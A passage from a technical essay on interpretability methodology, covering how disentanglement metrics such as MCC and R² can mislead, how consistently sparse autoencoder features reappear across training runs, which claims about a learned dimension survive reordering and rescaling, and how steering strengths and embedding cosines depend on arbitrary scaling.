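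In their electrical circuit, disentanglement can fall below 1 even when a code recovers every quantity up to scale. The circuit's resistance R depends on its temperature T through R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), where R₀, T₀ and α are constants, and its voltage is V = IR, where I is the current. The code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) should score 1 on every metric, and it does on MCC and R². But because temperature determines resistance, a probe can predict R from either T's dimension or R's own. If it uses T's dimension, that dimension appears to describe two quantities, which lowers the disentanglement score.

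The shorter code (T, I) still describes the circuit completely, whereas a code that omitted two of four independent quantities would lose half the information. MCC doesn't distinguish these cases because Joshi and colleagues average only over matched pairs. In their tests, it stayed at 1 even when a code kept only one of ten independent hidden numbers. Counting each missing number as zero would lower the score in that case, but it would also give the lossless code (T, I) only 0.5.

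R² did better. When the hidden numbers were independent, it fell in proportion to how many were missing. It stayed near 1 when the missing number was a function of one remaining number, as resistance can be of temperature. It should also have stayed near 1 when the missing number depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, but it fell. This looks like a weakness of the probe, since a flexible enough one could learn to multiply current by resistance.

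Joshi and colleagues prove that the disentanglement score approaches 1 however many independent numbers are missing, but in one of their experiments it falls steadily. The calculation may explain the conflict. The proof gives almost no weight to a number that the probe can't predict, whereas in the definition by Eastwood and colleagues, the contributions to each hidden number add up to one, so even contributions that are pure noise count in full.

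Extra dimensions can make MCC too low and disentanglement too high. If a code stores the voltage as two numbers, a₁ and a₂, with V = √(a₁² + a₂²), the voltage is fully recoverable, but MCC can pair it with only one of them. When Joshi and colleagues split each hidden number in this way, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per number to about 0.65 with ten, while disentanglement stayed near 1. For codes that mixed all the hidden numbers linearly, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to 10 dimensions per hidden number, although the mixing remained.

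With a trained model, it can be hard to tell which of these errors has occurred. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) report that on four datasets MCC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 when the code had more dimensions than there were concepts. They could not tell whether the larger codes were more mixed.

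### How correlation hides mixing

A thermostat can make temperature and current rise together, although neither determines the other. Such correlations raise the MCC of a mixed code. Take (z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂) again, and let the hidden numbers have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of z₁ with the first entry is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of that entry is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

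r = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ).

By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with the second entry, and the opposite pairing is never better, so r is the MCC. It is 1/√1.25 = 0.894 when the hidden numbers are uncorrelated and 1.45/√2.15 = 0.989 when their correlation is 0.9. The encoder mixes half of z₂ into the first entry in both cases. The score is higher in the second case because z₂ is nearly a copy of z₁, so adding half of it to z₁ does little more than rescale z₁. Strong negative correlations also push the score towards 1. The score is lowest, at 0.866, when ρ is −0.5.

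R² is 1 at every correlation below 1, which is correct for a score that allows linear mixing. The disentanglement score is near zero for most of the mixed codes that Joshi and colleagues tried, so it detects mixing but barely distinguishes a mixed code from a useless one. A rotation by 45 degrees mixes two hidden numbers equally, yet its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor, is 1. Joshi and colleagues measure the degree of mixing by the matrix's condition number and treat a value of 1 as no mixing, so their measure misses this case.

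A direct remedy is to test statistically whether each learned dimension is related to each hidden number when all the other hidden numbers are held fixed. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its score, T-MEX, counts how often the test results disagree with the pattern that a theorem predicts, so lower is better. For the mixed code, recovery up to order and scale predicts two relations. With enough data the tests find four, so the score is 2 whether ρ is 0 or 0.9.

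However, T-MEX doesn't measure the size of a relation. In a large enough sample, it treats the entries z₁ + 0.01z₂ and z₁ + 0.5z₂ as equally mixed. If the code is linear, regressing each learned entry on all the true ones gives the weights, which are 1 and 0.01 for the first entry and 1 and 0.5 for the second.

### What a random code scores

Even a code unrelated to the images has some correlation with the true heights in a finite sample. With n samples, each such correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 samples. The matching then picks out the largest ones. If the code has m dimensions, many more than the true code, Joshi and colleagues approximate the resulting MCC by

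√(2 log(m) / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 dimensions, log(m) is 9.21. The random code scores √(18.42/1,000) = 0.14 on 1,000 samples and √(18.42/100) = 0.43 on 100.

Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds about 0.1, but their formula doesn't depend on this ratio alone. Ten dimensions with 100 samples and 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 samples both have a ratio of 0.1, yet the formula gives a chance score of 0.21 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The number of samples matters far more than the number of dimensions. With 1,000 samples, doubling the dimensions from 10,000 to 20,000 leaves the chance score at about 0.14.

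The formula is also rough for small samples. When a random code had half as many dimensions as samples, Joshi and colleagues observed an MCC of 0.83, while the formula gives 0.48. Scoring a random code of the right size is safer than relying on the formula. R² stayed near zero in the same tests because the researchers computed it on samples that the probe had not seen.

MCC can also use separate samples for matching and scoring. *ICE-BeeM* found the matching on one half of the test data and computed the score on the other. With 10,000 random dimensions and 1,000 samples, the formula gives 0.19 for the 500 samples used for matching. On the other 500, the selected pairs have an average absolute correlation of about 0.04, because chance correlations in one half don't carry over to the other.

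### What to report with a score

A random code shows how much of a score is due to chance, but not how much is due to training. An untrained encoder still receives the images, so its output may already correlate with the hidden numbers. In simulations with ten hidden numbers, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* scored the raw observations as if they were the learned code and got an MCC of about 47 per cent and an R² of 62 to 68 per cent. Scores for an untrained encoder and for the raw observations are both worth reporting, especially as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random, frozen models matched fully trained ones on standard benchmarks.

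A reader also needs the correlations among the true hidden numbers. Suppose an encoder returns the red ball's height twice and leaves out the blue ball. Its MCC is about 0.5 if the heights are independent, but (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 if their correlation is 0.9, a score that would count as a success in many papers. The reader also needs to know how many learned dimensions, hidden numbers and samples there were, to work out the chance level and tell whether the matching left dimensions out.

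Finally, the report should state which transformations the score allows, and these should match the theorem under test. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions contrastive learning recovers the hidden numbers up to an orthogonal matrix, which may rotate all the axes. Linear R² is a suitable test of this, although it also accepts linear maps that stretch distances. A low MCC would not contradict the theorem, because a rotated code can satisfy the theorem even if none of its dimensions corresponds to a single hidden number.

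## What differs between training runs after order and scale are removed

Matching the dimensions of two codes and ignoring their lengths removes order and scale from the comparison, so any remaining disagreement between two training runs has another cause. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a direct test, because if one SAE is only a reordered and rescaled copy of another, each feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with that of its match in the other SAE.

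### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on several language models. Their main SAEs used TopK selection and had 32,768 features. They trained these SAEs on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 8 billion tokens of text. They used the same text in the same order for every SAE, so only the random starting weights differed.

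The researchers matched the features of two SAEs twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder row. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. Both shares hardly changed when each feature could take its nearest neighbour instead, so the matching method doesn't explain why they are low.

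Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model could tell with 86.5 per cent accuracy whether the feature was active in a piece of text. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Training more SAEs reduced the number of unshared features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

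The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added features to the dictionary or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that all SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so the researchers warn that similarities between those SAEs may partly come from the shared seed.

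### A uniqueness theorem and a score of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and argue that runs can agree closely. They start from a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. The theorem applies when every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of K. The dictionary meets the spark condition if two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same vector. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, which Wang and colleagues also assume for Ordered SAEs. The theorem is that, for a suitable set of codes, any two dictionaries that meet the condition and reproduce the data exactly with k-sparse codes differ only by permutation and rescaling.

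The theorem uses a set of k·C(K, k)² codes, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from K. For 16 features with three active, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 codes. For 16,384 features with only two active, it is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples than the theorem uses might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

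TopK training also doesn't guarantee the theorem's spark condition. Song and colleagues argue that training encourages a round trip, in which decoding a code f and encoding the result returns f. If this holds for every k-sparse code, the spark condition follows, because two codes that decode to the same vector must both equal the encoding of that vector. But perfect reconstruction ensures the round trip only for codes that the encoder produces. For example, if two features have the same direction and the encoder only ever uses the first, the reconstruction can be perfect even though the dictionary fails the condition.

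The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) measures agreement between two SAEs. It is the MCC between their decoder directions, with cosines in place of correlations. On synthetic data with 16 true directions, TopK SAEs of the right size scored 0.97 against the true directions, and standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. With 80 true directions and 160 features, a TopK SAE still scored 0.95 against the true directions, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other because the surplus features could settle on different directions. With 800 true directions and 80 features, the scores were 0.75 against the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

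On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. The average cosine was 0.51 for the group of features that were active least often and 0.96 for the group active most often. Pairs with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of the paired features' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

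### Why 0.80 and 42 per cent can both be right

PW-MCC is the mean cosine similarity between paired features, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that two SAEs share 80 per cent of their features. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the mean is 0.80, but only half the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the mean is the same and all of them pass. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to agree, which PW-MCC does not measure.

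Song and colleagues' SAEs also had half as many features, which tends to increase overlap, and learned from a different part of the network. For each architecture, they chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is the best result of a search and a typical SAE may score lower. But their training was shorter, which should have reduced the overlap.

The two papers also disagree about which SAE architecture is more consistent between runs. Song and colleagues found the highest consistency in TopK SAEs and a close variant, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than ReLU. Song and colleagues cite the 30 per cent overlap as a result for standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs, so it doesn't support switching to TopK. One possible reason the papers disagree is that many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs were rarely active.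 These features matched poorly between runs and lowered the average.

All these comparisons use the same training data for both runs. According to the forum post *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching*, changing the dataset affected the learned features more than changing the seed did. Two laboratories that train on different texts should therefore find less overlap than these studies report.

### Features that reappear and features that don't

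Comparing two runs shows whether a feature has a counterpart, but not how reliably it reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) were able to estimate this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and again only the starting weights differed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. A feature with a counterpart in 57 of them has a reappearance rate of 0.6.

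Two of these SAEs share about 75 per cent of their features on average. This is well above the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, but the matching rule here is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionary is half the size. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent, and the remaining 38 per cent fell in between.

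Unstable features had little effect on the network. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offset the difference in activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions. However, the test measures average effects, so a feature that matters only for a few unusual texts would barely change the result. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones.

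The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (one threshold per feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more consistent than TopK ones, but the ReLU SAE also explains less of the variance. It may be more stable partly because it leaves out what different runs would encode differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because JumpReLU explains as much variance as the largest TopK setting but has a third as many unstable features. Even with longer training, to 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the features in the main TopK setting were still unstable.

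### The same subspace with different axes

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something that every run has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The unstable features of one run span nearly the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one SAE's decoder directions worked almost as well on other SAEs.

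The unstable features spread over about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. Even a random subspace covering 60 per cent of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60 per cent of a random vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The close match between the main directions is therefore stronger evidence than the low rank alone.

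A small example shows how two SAEs can agree on a subspace and disagree on every feature. Suppose part of the activation vector varies freely in three dimensions. An SAE can describe this part exactly with six features: three perpendicular directions and their opposites, since coefficients can't be negative. The first run uses the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and the second uses

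(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3,

each set together with its opposites. The second set is also perpendicular, and each direction has length 1. Both SAEs reconstruct every vector perfectly and normally use three features to do so. But the highest cosine between a feature of the first run and any feature of the second is ⅔, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.7, the two runs share nothing.

The two codes still differ by mixing. Reordering the second run's features only changes which ones we compare, and rescaling them doesn't change their directions, so neither removes the mixing. For example, the vector (3, 0, 0) activates one feature in the first run, with a coefficient of 3, but three features in the second, with coefficients of 2, 2 and 1. If most vectors lay along the first run's axes, its code would be sparser and training could favour it. If the vectors are spread evenly in all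 directions, the data don't distinguish between the two sets of axes. ICA has the same problem with Gaussian sources.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight directions. In TopK SAEs trained from different seeds, the features for the 80 unrestricted directions reappeared almost every time, while those for the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theorem of Song and colleagues does not apply to this dictionary, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition for k = 8.

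The experiment shows that mixing within a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way. They also built new SAEs by pooling features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly retraining. These SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. When training continued, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

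### Removing a feature and removing its match

Two features with similar directions may still be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares features by their effect on the network's output. Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide a picture into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. Li subtracted one feature's contribution from every token at a chosen layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then repeated this with the feature's match in an SAE trained from another seed.

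A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In other words, the difference between the two effects could be at most half as large as the first effect. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting:

| Setting | Features per SAE | Active per token | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed |
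|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Unrelated features almost never passed. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a third control, with SAEs trained on random Gaussian data, one of 2,560 pairs passed in one setting and none passed in the other.

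The SAEs with the most active features had the fewest good matches. This fits the findings on TopK SAEs, although the settings also differ in model, layer and dictionary size. These SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the more consistent type on GPT-2, so SAE type alone doesn't guarantee agreement between training runs.

### The layer error, term by term

Running the later layers for every feature is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer. Let the first feature have direction d and coefficient z_t on token t, and let its match have d′ and z′_t. Both directions have length 1. The squared difference between their contributions, summed over all tokens, is

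Σ‖z_t d − z′_t d′‖² = Σz_t² + Σz′_t² − 2(d·d′)Σz_t z′_t.

Dividing by Σz_t² gives the layer error,

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

The 1 is the squared size of the first feature's contribution, and the other terms are measured relative to it. The number r is the overall size of the match's coefficients divided by that of the first feature's, so r² is the squared size of the match's contribution. The last term subtracts what the two contributions have in common, where c is the cosine between the two directions and ρ is the cosine between the two lists of coefficients. The value of ρ is 1 if the coefficients are proportional on every token and 0 if the features are never active on the same token.

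If the directions and activation patterns are identical, c and ρ are both 1 and the layer error is (1 − r)². A match with half the strength then has an error of 0.25, which is just low enough to pass. If two equally strong features point the same way but are never active together, the error is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from removing nothing in the second SAE. Such a pair would still get a perfect score on any measure that uses only decoder directions.

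The formula also shows that a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given c and ρ, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. With c = 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. Li fitted a rule that predicts passes from the two cosines alone, and the rule's threshold for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

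The layer error predicted the outcome of the full test well. A rule that accepted errors of up to 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the rule based on the two cosines. But later layers can amplify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and it kept failing the full test on new images.

### A copy that differs only by order and scale

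Before the main comparison, Li checked the test on copies with known answers. To make the first copy, Li shuffled the features of a trained SAE and rescaled each by a random positive factor, without changing the vector that each feature added to each token. The matching recovered the original order, and all 640 pairs passed the test.

For the second copy, Li kept every decoder direction in place but moved the encoder rows and biases to other features. Each matched pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, but the features now responded to different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

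Between 30 and 88 per cent of the pairs from separately trained SAEs failed. If the SAEs differed only by order and scale, every pair would have passed, as with the first copy, so these failures reflect real differences between the runs.

Li also tried to replace a feature with several features from the other SAE, including a weighted sum of all of them, but this rarely helped. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs in which at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower, and the weighted sum passed for at most 11 of them. This result is consistent with the idea that the runs mix the same subspace differently, because the six-feature example would also produce it. The feature (1, 0, 0) is active only when the first coordinate is positive, and no weighted sum of the second run's contributions has this property. Yet removing all six features from either SAE would delete the same three-dimensional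 part of the activation. Li replaced only one feature at a time, so the replacements don't test whether whole groups of features match between runs.

### How much mixing ICA removes from ordinary codes

Mixing between runs also occurs in ordinary, non-sparse network representations, where researchers can measure it directly. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two trained models give the same outputs and their decoders roughly preserve distances, their codes agree up to a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift). If the decoder stretches or shrinks local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining error is at most proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is about 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so even a decoder that nearly preserves distances can leave noticeable differences.

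The researchers then compared pairs of trained models by finding the best reordering with sign flips, the best rigid map with a common scale factor, and the best linear map from one code to the other. They also ran ICA separately on each code and matched the resulting dimensions. The table gives the average distance between the two codes for the same input, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two codes.

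| Models | Reordering | Rigid map | Linear map | ICA, then reordering | Gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Two masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders of two sizes | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| Two ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

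The gap between the first two columns is the disagreement that a rigid map can remove but a reordering can't. ICA closed between 25 and 59 per cent of this gap. The rigid and linear maps had an advantage because they were fitted using both codes, while ICA set the axes for each code using that code alone.

For the language models, ICA reduced the error only from 0.219 to 0.202. Even the best linear map left an error of 0.131, so more than half of the disagreement was not due to linear mixing. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of such models as excellent, but its error is more than three times that of the first pair of masked autoencoders. The researchers measured all these errors on the data they used to fit the maps, so errors on new data may be higher.

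To see whether the axes matter in practice, Nelson and colleagues studied the code learned by OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They whitened the code, then rotated it either with ICA or at random. They trained decision trees on each version to detect whether a particular gene had been altered, and tested them on images from other batches. Decision trees split the data on one dimension at a time, so they work better when useful information is concentrated in a few dimensions. Both rotations preserve all the information, but ICA gave better predictions than the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

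This method does not transfer directly to SAEs. An SAE decoder turns thousands of coefficients into a much shorter activation vector, so it can't preserve the distances between all possible codes. Standard ICA also finds at most as many sources as the activation vector has entries, but an SAE usually has many times more features.

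## What can be read from a single learned dimension

Suppose a researcher trains a model on video of the two balls and wants to describe the model's first dimension. Another equally accurate model may list the balls in the opposite order and measure them in centimetres. The researcher needs to know which statements hold for both models.

### The invariance criterion

A claim about a code is well defined only if its truth does not change under any transformation that the data do not rule out. Xi and Bloem-Reddy set the same condition for tasks. For example, "the first entry is smaller than the second" is true of the code (1, 3), but false if we swap the entries to get (3, 1) or rescale the first to get (100, 3). The claim is therefore not well defined if we know the code only up to order and scale.

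All of these codes fit the data equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The argument for the criterion also assumes that the claim is about the balls, and that every code describes the same balls in the same state. The same state can't make a claim both true and false. So if the claim holds for one code and fails for another, its truth depends on which code the speaker has in mind, and neither the claim nor the data determine which code that is.

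A critic could reject either starting point. Measuring the balls with a ruler distinguishes metres from centimetres, which leaves fewer possible transformations, and the criterion then applies to that smaller set. A critic who cares only about one saved model can also say that the claim is about that file, where it is either true or false.

The criterion comes from measurement theory. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) calls a statement about numerical quantities empirically meaningful only if its truth value is invariant under the transformations that the measurements allow. For example, the claim that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ has no truth value until someone names a unit, while the claim that its mass is at least ten times the earth's is true in every unit.

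The same chapter gives a less obvious example, in which a test only ranks people, so any increasing function of the scores would work equally well. A psychologist divides each score by the person's age and proposes that a higher ratio goes with a higher IQ. A seven-year-old who scores 3 has a ratio of 0.43, and a twelve-year-old who scores 7 has a ratio of 0.58. Changing the 3 to a 6 preserves the ranking of the scores but raises the first ratio to 0.86. The hypothesis now predicts the opposite order of IQs, so it isn't meaningful for this test.

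Suppes also found that valid reasoning can lead from true, meaningful statements to a meaningless one, and explored a logic with "meaningless" as a third truth value. This happens because this definition requires a sentence to be invariant in every possible situation. For a trained model, it is enough to compare the codes equivalent to that model's own. If the premises are true of all those codes, so is everything that follows from them.

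### Does a stated convention solve the problem?

A claim can also be true or false once its convention is stated. *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* (Dzhafarov) takes this argument furthest. Any unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can pass it once the speaker specifies the constants that depend on the choice of measurement. "The sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ times that of the standard kilogram" is true in every unit, because changing the unit rescales both values equally. Similarly, "this coefficient is above 10" passes the test when restated as "this coefficient is above 10 when the feature's direction has length 1".

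This objection is correct, but it doesn't justify the original claim. Mayo-Wilson, in *Measured Inference*, separates claims that include a scale from claims that don't. "Ada's height in inches is more than twice Boris's" includes one, so it has a truth value. A claim without a scale has a truth value only if all its versions with a scale agree. "Ada is three taller than Boris" has none, since Ada can't be both three inches and three feet taller. The criterion therefore shows which claims need a convention before anyone can check them, and it allows those claims once the convention is added.

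Some conventions carry over to other models better than others. Anyone can rescale the directions of another SAE trained with an L1 penalty to unit length. "Feature 1,234 in the published file" identifies a feature unambiguously, but the number doesn't help find the same feature in a second training run.

A convention also doesn't establish how the code is related to the quantity behind it. Mayo-Wilson illustrates this with memory experiments, following an argument that Geoffrey Loftus made in 1978. Suppose the rate at which people recall letters falls by 0.25 in one group and by 0.08 in another. If recall is a suitably curved function of memory strength, strength may have fallen by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second. The claim that recall fell more in the first group is well defined and true, but the same claim about memory strength needs the further assumption that recall is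 a linear function of strength. Similarly, a coefficient's rise of 2 under a stated convention doesn't establish how much the concept it is supposed to track has changed.

### Which claims survive

In the table below, a claim about "the dimension" follows that dimension to its new position when the list is reordered.

| Claim | Survives reordering and positive rescaling | What else would destroy it |
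|---|---|---|
| The dimension is number 17 | no | already lost |
| Its value exceeds another dimension's on the same input | no | already lost |
| Which inputs activate it | yes | offset, mixing |
| The order of inputs by its value | yes | sign flip, mixing |
| The ratio of its values on two inputs | yes | offset, mixing |
| The ratio of two differences in its value | yes | mixing |
| The effect of removing it | yes | offset, mixing |

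Suppose feature A has coefficients of 2, 4 and 0 on three sentences, and feature B has 3, 0 and 1. B is larger than A on the first sentence. If we halve B's coefficients and double its direction vector, B has 1.5, 0 and 0.5, and is smaller than A on the first sentence. But B is still active only on the first and third sentences, and three times as strong on the first as on the third. Removing B also has the same effect, because the vector it adds to each activation hasn't changed.

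A sign flip turns B's original coefficients into −3, 0 and −1, which reverses the order of the sentences but keeps the ratio of 3. Adding an offset of 1 to the original coefficients gives 4, 1 and 2. The differences between values are unchanged, but the ratio of the first to the third falls from 3 to 2, and the feature now seems active in every sentence. Setting the coefficient to zero no longer removes the feature, because zero now stands for an original value of −1. Mixing does the most damage, because it can change even the order of the sentences and removing the mixed entry no longer isolates B's contribution. For example, if B's entry becomes the sum of A and B, its values are 5, 4 and 1.

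Features can be compared, even if their units differ, by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its direction. The product is the length of the vector that the feature adds. Coefficients can also be compared directly where the mechanism forces two dimensions to share a unit, as it does for balls that influence each other equally.

For one trained SAE with ReLU or a fixed threshold, only the order and positive scale of the features are arbitrary, and every "yes" in the table holds. The data don't determine the features this closely across separately trained SAEs, which disagree even after their features are matched. Removing a given feature therefore has a well-defined effect in one SAE, but another SAE may have no feature with the same effect.

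### How strong is a dose of 10?

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the model's activation vectors while it generates text. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this by clamping the feature's coefficient to a chosen value. If the direction has length 1, setting the coefficient to 10 adds a vector of length 10. In an equivalent SAE, the direction might have length 10 and the coefficients might be a tenth as large, so setting the coefficient to 10 would add a vector of length 100.

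Setting a feature's coefficient to twice its observed maximum has the same effect in both SAEs. If the largest coefficient in a collection of texts is 5 in the first SAE, it is 0.5 in the second, and either way the feature adds a vector of length 10. But that length depends on the texts. A larger collection might contain a sentence with a coefficient of 8 in the first SAE, which would raise the length from 10 to 16. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps features to one or two times their mean coefficient on true-positive cases. A mean depends less on a single extreme text, but it still changes with the choice of cases.

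Steering strengths are harder to compare across models. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, start from a strength of 5, which worked well on the small model GPT-2. For another model, they multiply this strength by that model's mean nonzero coefficient on reference texts, divided by GPT-2's. If GPT-2's mean were 2 and the other model's were 20, the new strength would be 50. In their tests, this rule achieved at least 93 per cent of the improvement found by an exhaustive search for the best strength.

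The method raises many features at once, each in proportion to how much more strongly it responds to texts on the target topic than to general texts. Rescaling every feature by the same factor doesn't change the result. Rescaling each feature by a different factor doesn't change the mix of directions either, because each feature's score and coefficient change together. But it can change the overall strength, because the method divides by the highest score, which may not change by the same factor as the mean coefficient. The method is therefore safest when all the SAEs use the same scaling convention.

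Scaling directions to unit length does not remove differences between models in the scale of their activation vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added multiples of unit-length directions to three language models. The average length of an activation vector on their prompts was 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, so they used strengths of up to 10, 400 and 1,000, respectively. A strength of 10 is about 29 per cent of the average length in Llama but only 0.6 per cent in Qwen.

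The order of unlabelled features also matters for steering. Joshi and colleagues prove that sparse shift autoencoders recover steering directions up to permutation and rescaling. A user therefore has to try each direction, read the generated text to see which concept changed, and search for a suitable strength. The unknown scale in their theorem may also be negative, so a direction expected to turn English into French may turn French into English.

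### Cosine similarity between items

Recommender systems give each user and each item, such as a film, a short code called an embedding. A user's predicted interest in an item is the dot product of their two codes, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Engineers often reuse the item codes to find similar items by computing the cosine of the angle between two codes. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that these cosines can be arbitrary.

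Two items and one user are enough to see why:

| Scaling of the item axes | Items | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (6, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0 |
| first axis times 3 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0.8 |
| second axis times 3 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (6, ⅔) | 8 and 4 | −0.8 |

The user's entries shrink by the same factor as the items' entries grow, so every prediction stays the same. But the items are unrelated in the first row, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Steck and colleagues also give the extreme case of a model with as many dimensions as items, where one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

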